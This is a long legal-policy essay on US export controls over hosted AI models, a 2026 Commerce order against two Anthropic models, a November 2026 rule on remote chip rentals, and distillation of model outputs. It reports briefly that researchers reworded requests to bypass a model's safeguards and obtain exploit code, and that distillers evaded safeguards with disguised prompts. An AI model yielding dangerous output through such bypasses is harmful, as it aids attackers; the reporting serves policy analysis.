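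The November rule did not replace the control on weights with a new one. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips, servers and data centres but does not mention weights. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still add a control on weights.

The entry, 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from foreign nationals. But even if BIS had been enforcing it, the entry would not have covered foreign customers who used those models over the internet, because the rule deliberately left that kind of access unrestricted.

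## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of hosted models as an export for 18 days in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep two of them from foreigners. BIS had told companies since 2009 that foreign customers could use services on American computers without an export licence. Commerce withdrew its order before a court could rule on it, so the question is still open. BIS's older guidance is more convincing than the theory behind the order, although some of a model's answers could themselves be exports.

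### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why Anthropic needed one.

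In the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

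The reported trigger was a finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had worded requests in a way that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the finding, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

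Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), reports that Sacks thought the bypass could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the finding narrow. When Anthropic repeated the work, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

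If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the results Amazon demonstrated gave attackers nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a different worry, reported by a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

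Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and intensive talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

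By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to future models whose abilities matter for national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The order therefore worked mainly as a bargaining tool. Commerce imposed a licence requirement, negotiated for two and a half weeks and then removed it.

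### What the government left unexplained

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter that Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

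Lutnick gave only a partial answer in his letter of 26 June. He wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks" (the chance that a model would reach someone it was not meant for) and that suitable safeguards were now in place. He added, without elaborating, that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

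It is also unclear what would subject another model to the same treatment. Hoefer distinguishes two possible tests. Under the first, a government could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, so Anthropic's comparison with other models would be a strong defence. Under the second, a government could control any model that has a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. The second test would make the comparison irrelevant, but it would cover nearly every leading model.

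Hoefer's best argument for the broader test is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This is a good reason for caution with weights, but a weaker one for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off.

Commerce did not say why it had singled out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers suspected a link to the Pentagon's February decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

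### Does the model cross the border?

The main sentence of Lutnick's order required a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" but did not mention answering queries. If answering a query does not export the model, Anthropic could in theory have kept serving foreign customers without breaking the order.

Commerce clearly read "export" more widely, to include access. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5, and in the same letter he lifted the requirement for a licence to export the model to them. Relying on the narrower reading would have risked criminal penalties, so Anthropic had good reason not to.

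When a customer in London queries a hosted model, the weights stay where they are. BIS has considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how it would apply the rules to particular facts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) said that a company that let customers store data and run programs on its computers was providing computing power, and that this service was outside the EAR because the company did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The company therefore had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality. In 2011 BIS said that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for foreign employees who administered their systems, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

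The closest match to a hosted model is the case in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), in which customers used the seller's own software over the internet without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, so some foreign governments could use encryption software on an American server even though they would have needed a licence to receive a copy.

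Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that it is odd not to count remote use as an export, since a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server can do exactly what someone with an installed copy can do. The objection is stronger for AI, because the purpose of controlling a model is to deny people its abilities. But ECRA defines an export by the movement or release of an item. The objection is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that existing law already covers remote use.

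A better distinction between a model and Photoshop is that a model's answer can include knowledge from its training that the customer did not have. In the 2014 opinion, BIS described a customer who sends data to a server and gets the processed data back. It left room for cases like a model's answer when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". A particular answer might therefore be an export, but that would not mean the provider had exported the model.

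The opinions lack the force of regulation. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations, so Commerce could argue that an advanced AI model is a new case. But all three opinions were still on BIS's public *Advisory Opinions* list at the end of May 2026, two weeks before the order. Companies had also relied on them for years. For example, the software trade association BSA (2023) quoted the 2009 and 2014 opinions in comments to BIS.

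Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill is only moderate evidence that BIS did not already have this power, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

### Does a query release the model?

When a Canadian student in Boston queries Fable 5, nothing has to leave the country. To treat the query as an export, Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which would require showing that answering a query releases the model.

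The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains what counts as a release. An inspection is a release only if it actually reveals the technology or source code. Briefly seeing a machine may not be enough to learn how to build it, and "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sees only its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a query as releasing the model.

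The essay also compares hosted models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in Boston a complete working program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct some of the source code from it. It is hard to see why a few answers from a model would be a release if handing over the whole program is not.

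This comparison is useful only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad, for example to Toronto, is an export of software. For customers there, a provider has to rely on the cloud opinions.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. But most customers never try to distill a model, so the argument would at most support limits on people who query one in bulk. An order covering every foreign person treats the possibility of distillation as a release, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's position on potential access.

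The 2016 rule creates another difficulty for the distillation argument. BIS explained that if someone uses a password to take technology out of a database, that person causes the release, not whoever stored the technology there. By the same reasoning, a customer who distils a model might be responsible for any export, rather than the provider. The comparison is imperfect because the provider itself sends each answer.

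Commerce had a stronger case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. A lawyer could argue that weights resemble object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. But BIS had classed weights as technology in its 2025 control-list entry, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export law.

The order was stricter here than the old entry, which had exempted a US developer's permanent foreign staff. For two weeks, a British engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to work on either model. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

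### Can an answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a more promising theory, which is that a model's answer may itself be an export. In export law, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Suppose a customer in Toronto asks a model how to make a controlled type of laser, and its answer includes the missing production steps. The provider has then sent that information to Canada, whether or not it has also released the model.

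Under the ordinary rules, a model's answer needs a licence only if the information is unpublished, is specific enough to count as technology for a controlled item, and is subject to a control that applies to the customer's country. Textbook material is probably not controlled technology, but an unpublished production method that the model works out might be.

Rozenshtein suggests that information for carrying out cyberattacks could qualify. This is plausible for some answers, such as detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. Most code reviews would not qualify, because a list of bugs in an ordinary program is not enough information to develop or use a controlled item.

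The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He required a licence for the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. It is also hard to justify a ban in advance with this theory, because until a customer asks a question there is no answer to release, only potential access to one.

A rule that controls a model's answers would normally lead a provider to filter the dangerous ones. Blocking every foreign user makes sense only if the filters are unreliable, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were. The legal argument therefore depends on technical evidence that the department did not set out in its order.

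If Rozenshtein's theory is right, it applies even without an is-informed letter, so a provider may already need a licence for any model output that transfers controlled technology abroad. This could affect every company with a capable hosted model. Identity checks alone would not solve the problem, because the licence requirement depends on the content of the output.

Mayer Brown notes in an analysis on Mondaq that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to AI models like today's.

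Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because it was already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, but it seems weak. BIS treats software as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but they could not download or share its weights.

The table applies BIS's published positions to some common cases.

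| Case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A developer sends private weights to a company in London | Export of the weights |
| A British engineer works with private weights in California | Probably a deemed export |
| A programmer in Toronto gets help with an ordinary app | No export of the model |
| A Canadian student in Boston asks for help with an essay | No deemed export of the model |
| A customer in Toronto receives unpublished technology for a controlled item | Probably an export of that information |

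Even where there is an export, the developer does not always need a licence.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22 of the EAR. Both let Commerce require a licence for exports that would not otherwise need one, but they do not broaden what counts as an export, so they do not solve the problem of remote access.

Section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An advanced model could reasonably fall into this category. But the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice process, which they read section 4817(b)(2) as requiring before the department identifies a technology for control. If Commerce skipped a required step, the order would have been open to legal challenge even as a control on the weights.

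The narrower section 744.22 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the two models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for finding such a risk, but calls it unprecedented to go from that risk to requiring a licence for every foreign person.

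The best argument for extending a ban beyond Chinese and Russian customers is that a narrower ban would be easy to avoid through diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore or pay someone in France to send the queries, and Anthropic would find it hard to tell.

But the order does not divide users according to that risk. The same officer could use an American front company or a stolen American account. Under the order, a Chinese citizen with permanent residency in the United States could have kept using the model, while a researcher at a British government institute could not have. The risk of diversion justifies checking customers more carefully, but it is a poor reason to sort them by whether they are American.

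Is-informed letters are usually much narrower. According to Just Security, Commerce has often used them to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, and they often precede a broader public rule.

BIS could have avoided the dispute over exports by using section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what Americans and American companies do for certain users, even when no item moves. In 2009 BIS confirmed that this rule can apply to cloud services if the provider knows it is directly helping with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons. Since 2021 the section has also covered services for military-intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. BIS could have used it to stop Anthropic from serving a suspected intelligence front, though the military-intelligence part would not have allowed it to cut off programmers in Canada in general.

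Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set out technical criteria for dangerous models in a temporary control-list entry. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered, but BIS would still have to show that remote use exports the listed item.

### Would sanctions law work better?

The Treasury Department's sanctions do not depend on an export in the same way. Most are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict many transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Treasury has used this power to limit certain cloud-based services to Russia. BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that a cloud company might need a Treasury licence for some customers, even though the service was outside the EAR.

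An AI provider can break sanctions law by selling access to a barred customer, even if it sends no technology abroad. A government that wants to keep named Russian companies from using a hosted model would do better with sanctions than with export controls.

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis for the June 2026 order than the EAR. Sanctions normally target particular countries, people or activities, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The essay also considers a 2019 executive order in which President Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology. He issued it to deal with imports from foreign adversaries, so it offers little support for stopping Canadians from using an American service.

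The Berman Amendment also limits IEEPA by preventing the president from using the act to control informational materials such as books and films. Treasury's rules limit this exemption to material that already exists. A model writes its answer only after the customer asks for it, so offering a hosted model looks more like providing a service than selling books, even though the answers are usually text.

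A court might still reject a ban that kept people from ordinary information. The amendment reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information, and nobody can easily separate a model's dangerous answers from its harmless ones before the customer asks a question. But the exemption applies only to sanctions under IEEPA, so it would not directly protect a provider from an order under ECRA.

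Commerce also could not rely on Treasury's broader powers under IEEPA, because BIS had issued the order under ECRA, which has its own definition of an export. Treasury's power to restrict cloud services does not mean that using a cloud service releases technology under the EAR.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The order faced one reported challenge in court. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It said that losing Fable 5 had disrupted its product and caused harm it could not repair later, because its competitors were moving quickly.

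Legion asked the court to cancel the directive. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. ECRA exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute was especially important.

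Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, also asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A ruling could have settled that question for every provider of hosted models.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court never decided whether a query is an export or whether an answer can be controlled technology. A developer that receives a similar letter would have to cut off its foreign users or risk prosecution while it argued those questions in court.

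## Who may rent advanced chips from afar?

In 2025 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could apparently rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. Large rentals of this kind have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026. The rule is formally a control on chips, but it is the closest the United States has come to a general control on an AI service.

### Why companies could rent what they could not buy

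BIS's 2023 chip rules required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review points out that the rules did not say whether "for" covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them. Suppose a Malaysian company bought and operated 5,000 chips and rented time on them to a developer in Shanghai. The developer never received a chip, and under BIS's 2009 advice on cloud services the rental itself needed no licence, so the arrangement looked lawful.

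BIS now says that some of these rentals violated its rules from the start. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS claims in its introduction to the November rule that "for an entity" always covered cases where a Chinese company indirectly bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

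BIS has a reasonable argument in extreme cases, since a data centre built to serve a single Chinese tenant is, in ordinary English, "for" that tenant. But it is hard to read a 50 per cent test into the word "for". WilmerHale also notes that BIS had lobbied for a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

### Two earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would have required the companies to collect names, addresses and payment details, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted service for particular customers or countries.

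The proposal relied on the president's emergency powers under IEEPA, so the department did not have to show that renting out a chip was an export. But it would mainly have required cloud providers to identify and report customers, so a Chinese company that gave its real name could have kept renting unless the department took further action. President Trump revoked the order that called for the training reports in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

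The second attempt was the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers, so BIS could regulate foreign persons who use the internet to access items under its jurisdiction. BIS would have to write a rule before anyone needed a licence for such access.

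The Act's wording could probably cover hosted models too, though its supporters mostly talk about chips. A developer's private weights are an item under BIS's jurisdiction. Someone who rents a chip never possesses it, so "access" has to include using an item that stays with its owner. By the same reasoning, a customer who queries a hosted model has access to its weights. The customer also uses the chips that run the model, and BIS already controls those chips.

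A court might read the Act more narrowly, since the Act was meant to close a gap in the chip rules. BIS has removed its control-list entry for model weights, so a rule based on the list would need a new entry. But if the broad reading is right, the Commerce Department could repeat its June 2026 order to Anthropic without showing that answering a query exports the model.

### What the November rule requires

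The Senate had not passed the Act when BIS issued its own rule. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR and calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters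 in China.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. For example, a seller in California may have to ask a data centre in Japan who owns the companies that rent from it.

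The rule also applies after the chips arrive. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 chips to serve local banks and later decides to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that American companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the licence requirement either, because the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

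BIS adds up the computing power across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres are sites whose connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data.

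The rule makes an exception for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese social network could rent chips to choose which videos to show its users, but not to generate the videos. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction contradicts this exception by allowing data centres that serve recommender systems to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

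The table shows how section 744.24 would apply to some simple cases, assuming that the supplier or operator knows the facts.

| Case | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes |
| It rents the developer only 500 | No, but BIS's 2023 rule may apply if the developer uses over half the site |
| Two linked sites in Japan and Norway rent the developer 400 each | Yes |
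| A Korean company rents 1,000 in Japan to train a model for a Chinese carmaker | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 in Japan only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports it |
| A data centre in Virginia rents the developer 1,000 | No |

BIS reviews applications case by case, so a renter has a better chance of approval than most Chinese buyers of advanced chips, whose applications face a presumption of denial.

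A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but section 744.24 applies if it rents too many of them to Chinese customers.

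### Customers who train or supply models for others

The Korean case in the table depends on the rule's introduction, which applies the licence requirement to indirect access. Holland & Knight quotes the key passage. It covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a company from a restricted country, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models" to that company. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order uses in place of AI.)

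The word "providing" could extend the licence requirement to some hosted models. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run its model, and a Chinese bank buys access through an API. The developer is arguably providing a model to the bank. If all 1,000 chips count, the data centre needs a licence because of the bank, even though the bank's queries might use only two chips.

A narrower reading fits the text of section 744.24 better. The threshold counts computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies, so only the bank's share should count, and an ordinary API customer would never come near 12 million TPP. If a restricted company were training a model, the whole cluster would count, because all of it would be working on that model. BIS has not settled this, and a cautious operator may tell its tenants not to serve Chinese companies.

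### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

With newer hardware, the same total takes far fewer chips. The National Law Review calculates that four racks of Nvidia's GB300, with 72 chips each, exceed it.

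If 758 H100s average 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. At that rate, they would need over ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold that BIS once used for controlling model weights.

A developer that stays under the limit therefore cannot train one of the largest models in a useful time, but it can still train a good one. In less than seven months, the same 758 chips could train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

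The limit is also generous for running models. If each copy of a one-trillion-parameter model takes thirteen H100s, 758 H100s could hold 58 copies. BIS says it wants to prevent restricted companies from training or running advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to preventing training.

The new threshold is less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly licence-free allowance of 26.9 million TPP. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, described that allowance as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The difference grows with time, because a customer using the old allowance in full could have built up about 5,100 H100s in three years, while the new limit applies to the total a data centre provides at any one time.

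The threshold measures speed, so it does not depend on how long a rental lasts. Renting 7,580 H100s for nine days gives a developer the same number of operations as renting 758 for 90 days, but only the shorter rental clearly exceeds the threshold.

### Many small rentals

A Chinese developer that wants 3,000 H100s could rent 750 from each of four unconnected companies. Each company would provide about 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold.

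Training a single model across the four sites would be harder, since the chips would have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances. If the developer connected the sites itself, BIS might say they had become linked data centres, but the four operators might never find out about the connection. The developer wouldn't need to connect the sites to run separate experiments at each one, generate training data or serve its own customers.

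When several restricted companies rent from the same data centre, the rule also does not clearly settle whether to add their rentals together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests adding them, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group.

If BIS adds the rentals together, ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, although none of them could train a large model. If BIS counts each company separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies without a licence, for a total of 14,000. Some of those companies might be fronts for one developer. The ownership checks are meant to catch this, but they rely on foreign data centres to find out who owns shell companies.

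The largest gap in the November rule is data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. The National Law Review therefore concludes that the rule does not cover renting it. By contrast, the 2024 customer-identity proposal would have covered American cloud companies but missed an independent data centre in Malaysia.

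### Controlling a service through its hardware

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) observes that export controls now require licences "based on services provided through the use of items". The rule attaches these conditions to the chips. Because BIS keeps authority over a chip abroad, it can require a licence based on the chip's intended use without deciding whether renting out computing power is itself an export.

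BIS used the same method on a smaller scale in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). The rule makes it a licence condition that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It also deals with the transfer of weights that customers train on the chips, so conditions on hardware can reach models as well as services.

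The method has a good legal basis when someone sells new chips, because the sale is plainly an export. It is also defensible when a data centre changes how it uses its chips, because ECRA defines an in-country transfer to include a change of use. But WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule without a new statute.

The weakest part concerns rentals that were already under way. A data centre that was providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out must have a licence, not just have applied for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. But the chips have not moved and their use has not changed, and WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the data centre would be breaking. The rule also doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it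 may include anything above 12 million TPP.

BIS's stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". The threat could work even if the legal theory behind it is weak, because a data centre that cannot buy new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer.

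### Could the same method work for hosted models?

Hosted models also run on chips, so BIS could write a similar rule for them. For example, it could require a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that runs powerful closed models for Chinese companies. Or it could approve the sale only if the companies running models there check their customers' identities.

This would work reasonably well for large private installations. If a developer reserved 1,000 chips in Singapore to run its model for one Chinese company, the data centre's operator could identify the customer and measure how much computing power it received. The rule would also cover models from any country if they ran on chips under US jurisdiction.

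But the rule would not cover a developer that answers queries using chips in the United States, because those chips have never been exported. Developers could respond to the rule by moving their foreign customers to American data centres. A typical question and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text, so serving a customer in Shanghai from Virginia is practical. To control the service, BIS would need some other authority, such as the Remote Access Security Act.

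Computing power is also a poor measure of the danger from a single user. A hacking group that kept 13 H100s busy around the clock would use about 206,000 TPP, less than 2 per cent of the current threshold. BIS could not lower the threshold enough to include that group without also including many ordinary businesses. A threshold based on the model's abilities would make more sense, but a chip seller has no good way to test them.

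The seller is also too far from the user to check how its chips are used. It may supply a data centre, which rents to a cloud company, which rents to a model developer, which sells access to an app with a million users. Unlike the developer, the seller cannot see requests. It would have to rely on assurances passed along the chain, and one careless or dishonest company could make them worthless.

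Finally, conditions on chips cannot control a model that someone runs on other hardware. A Chinese company that obtained the weights could run them on chips it already had in China, or on chips that the United States does not control. Running a model takes few chips, so the company could evade a rule on hosted models this way much more easily than it could evade the limits on training.

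## Can a hosted model be copied through its answers, and can the law stop it?

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a hosted model's skills without getting its weights. American companies say Chinese competitors are doing this on a very large scale. No US statute specifically covers distillation, and the laws a provider could use in court fit it badly.

### What distillation copies

The developer trains its own model to reproduce the saved answers, one token at a time. The new model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the token in the saved answer more likely. Developers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of that token's probability. If the probability is 20 per cent, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 80 per cent, the error falls to about 0.2.

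A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If the model is completing "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra a probability of 97 per cent and Sydney 2 per cent. The company can train a smaller model on both figures, while a customer usually sees only the word "Canberra" and so learns less from each answer.

Copying works well for skills that are visible in the text of an answer, such as the steps of a calculation. DeepSeek tested this on its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1, and the model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers. The gain would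 probably be smaller for a developer whose model was already nearly as good as the one it was copying.

Training on a model's answers transfers broad knowledge less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but the imitations had copied its style more than its knowledge and barely improved on tasks that the collected answers did not cover.

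A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, since its developer can leave refusals out of the training data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), distillation helped a model in the company's own experiments gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic did not publish figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

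Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that a distiller's requests can look ordinary. In its example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### What the companies have reported

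OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that most of the hostile distillation on its platform appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. It said DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to collect its models' reasoning, and that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model resembled theirs in structure and phrasing. The resemblance is fairly weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on it can pick up ChatGPT's habits by accident.

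Google reported a sharp rise in distillation campaigns from China and elsewhere. One used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning abilities of Google's Gemini model.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

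| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
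| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

The totals cover periods that differ too much for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's July total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day. Moonshot's campaign averaged about 250,000 a day if it ran for the full three months.

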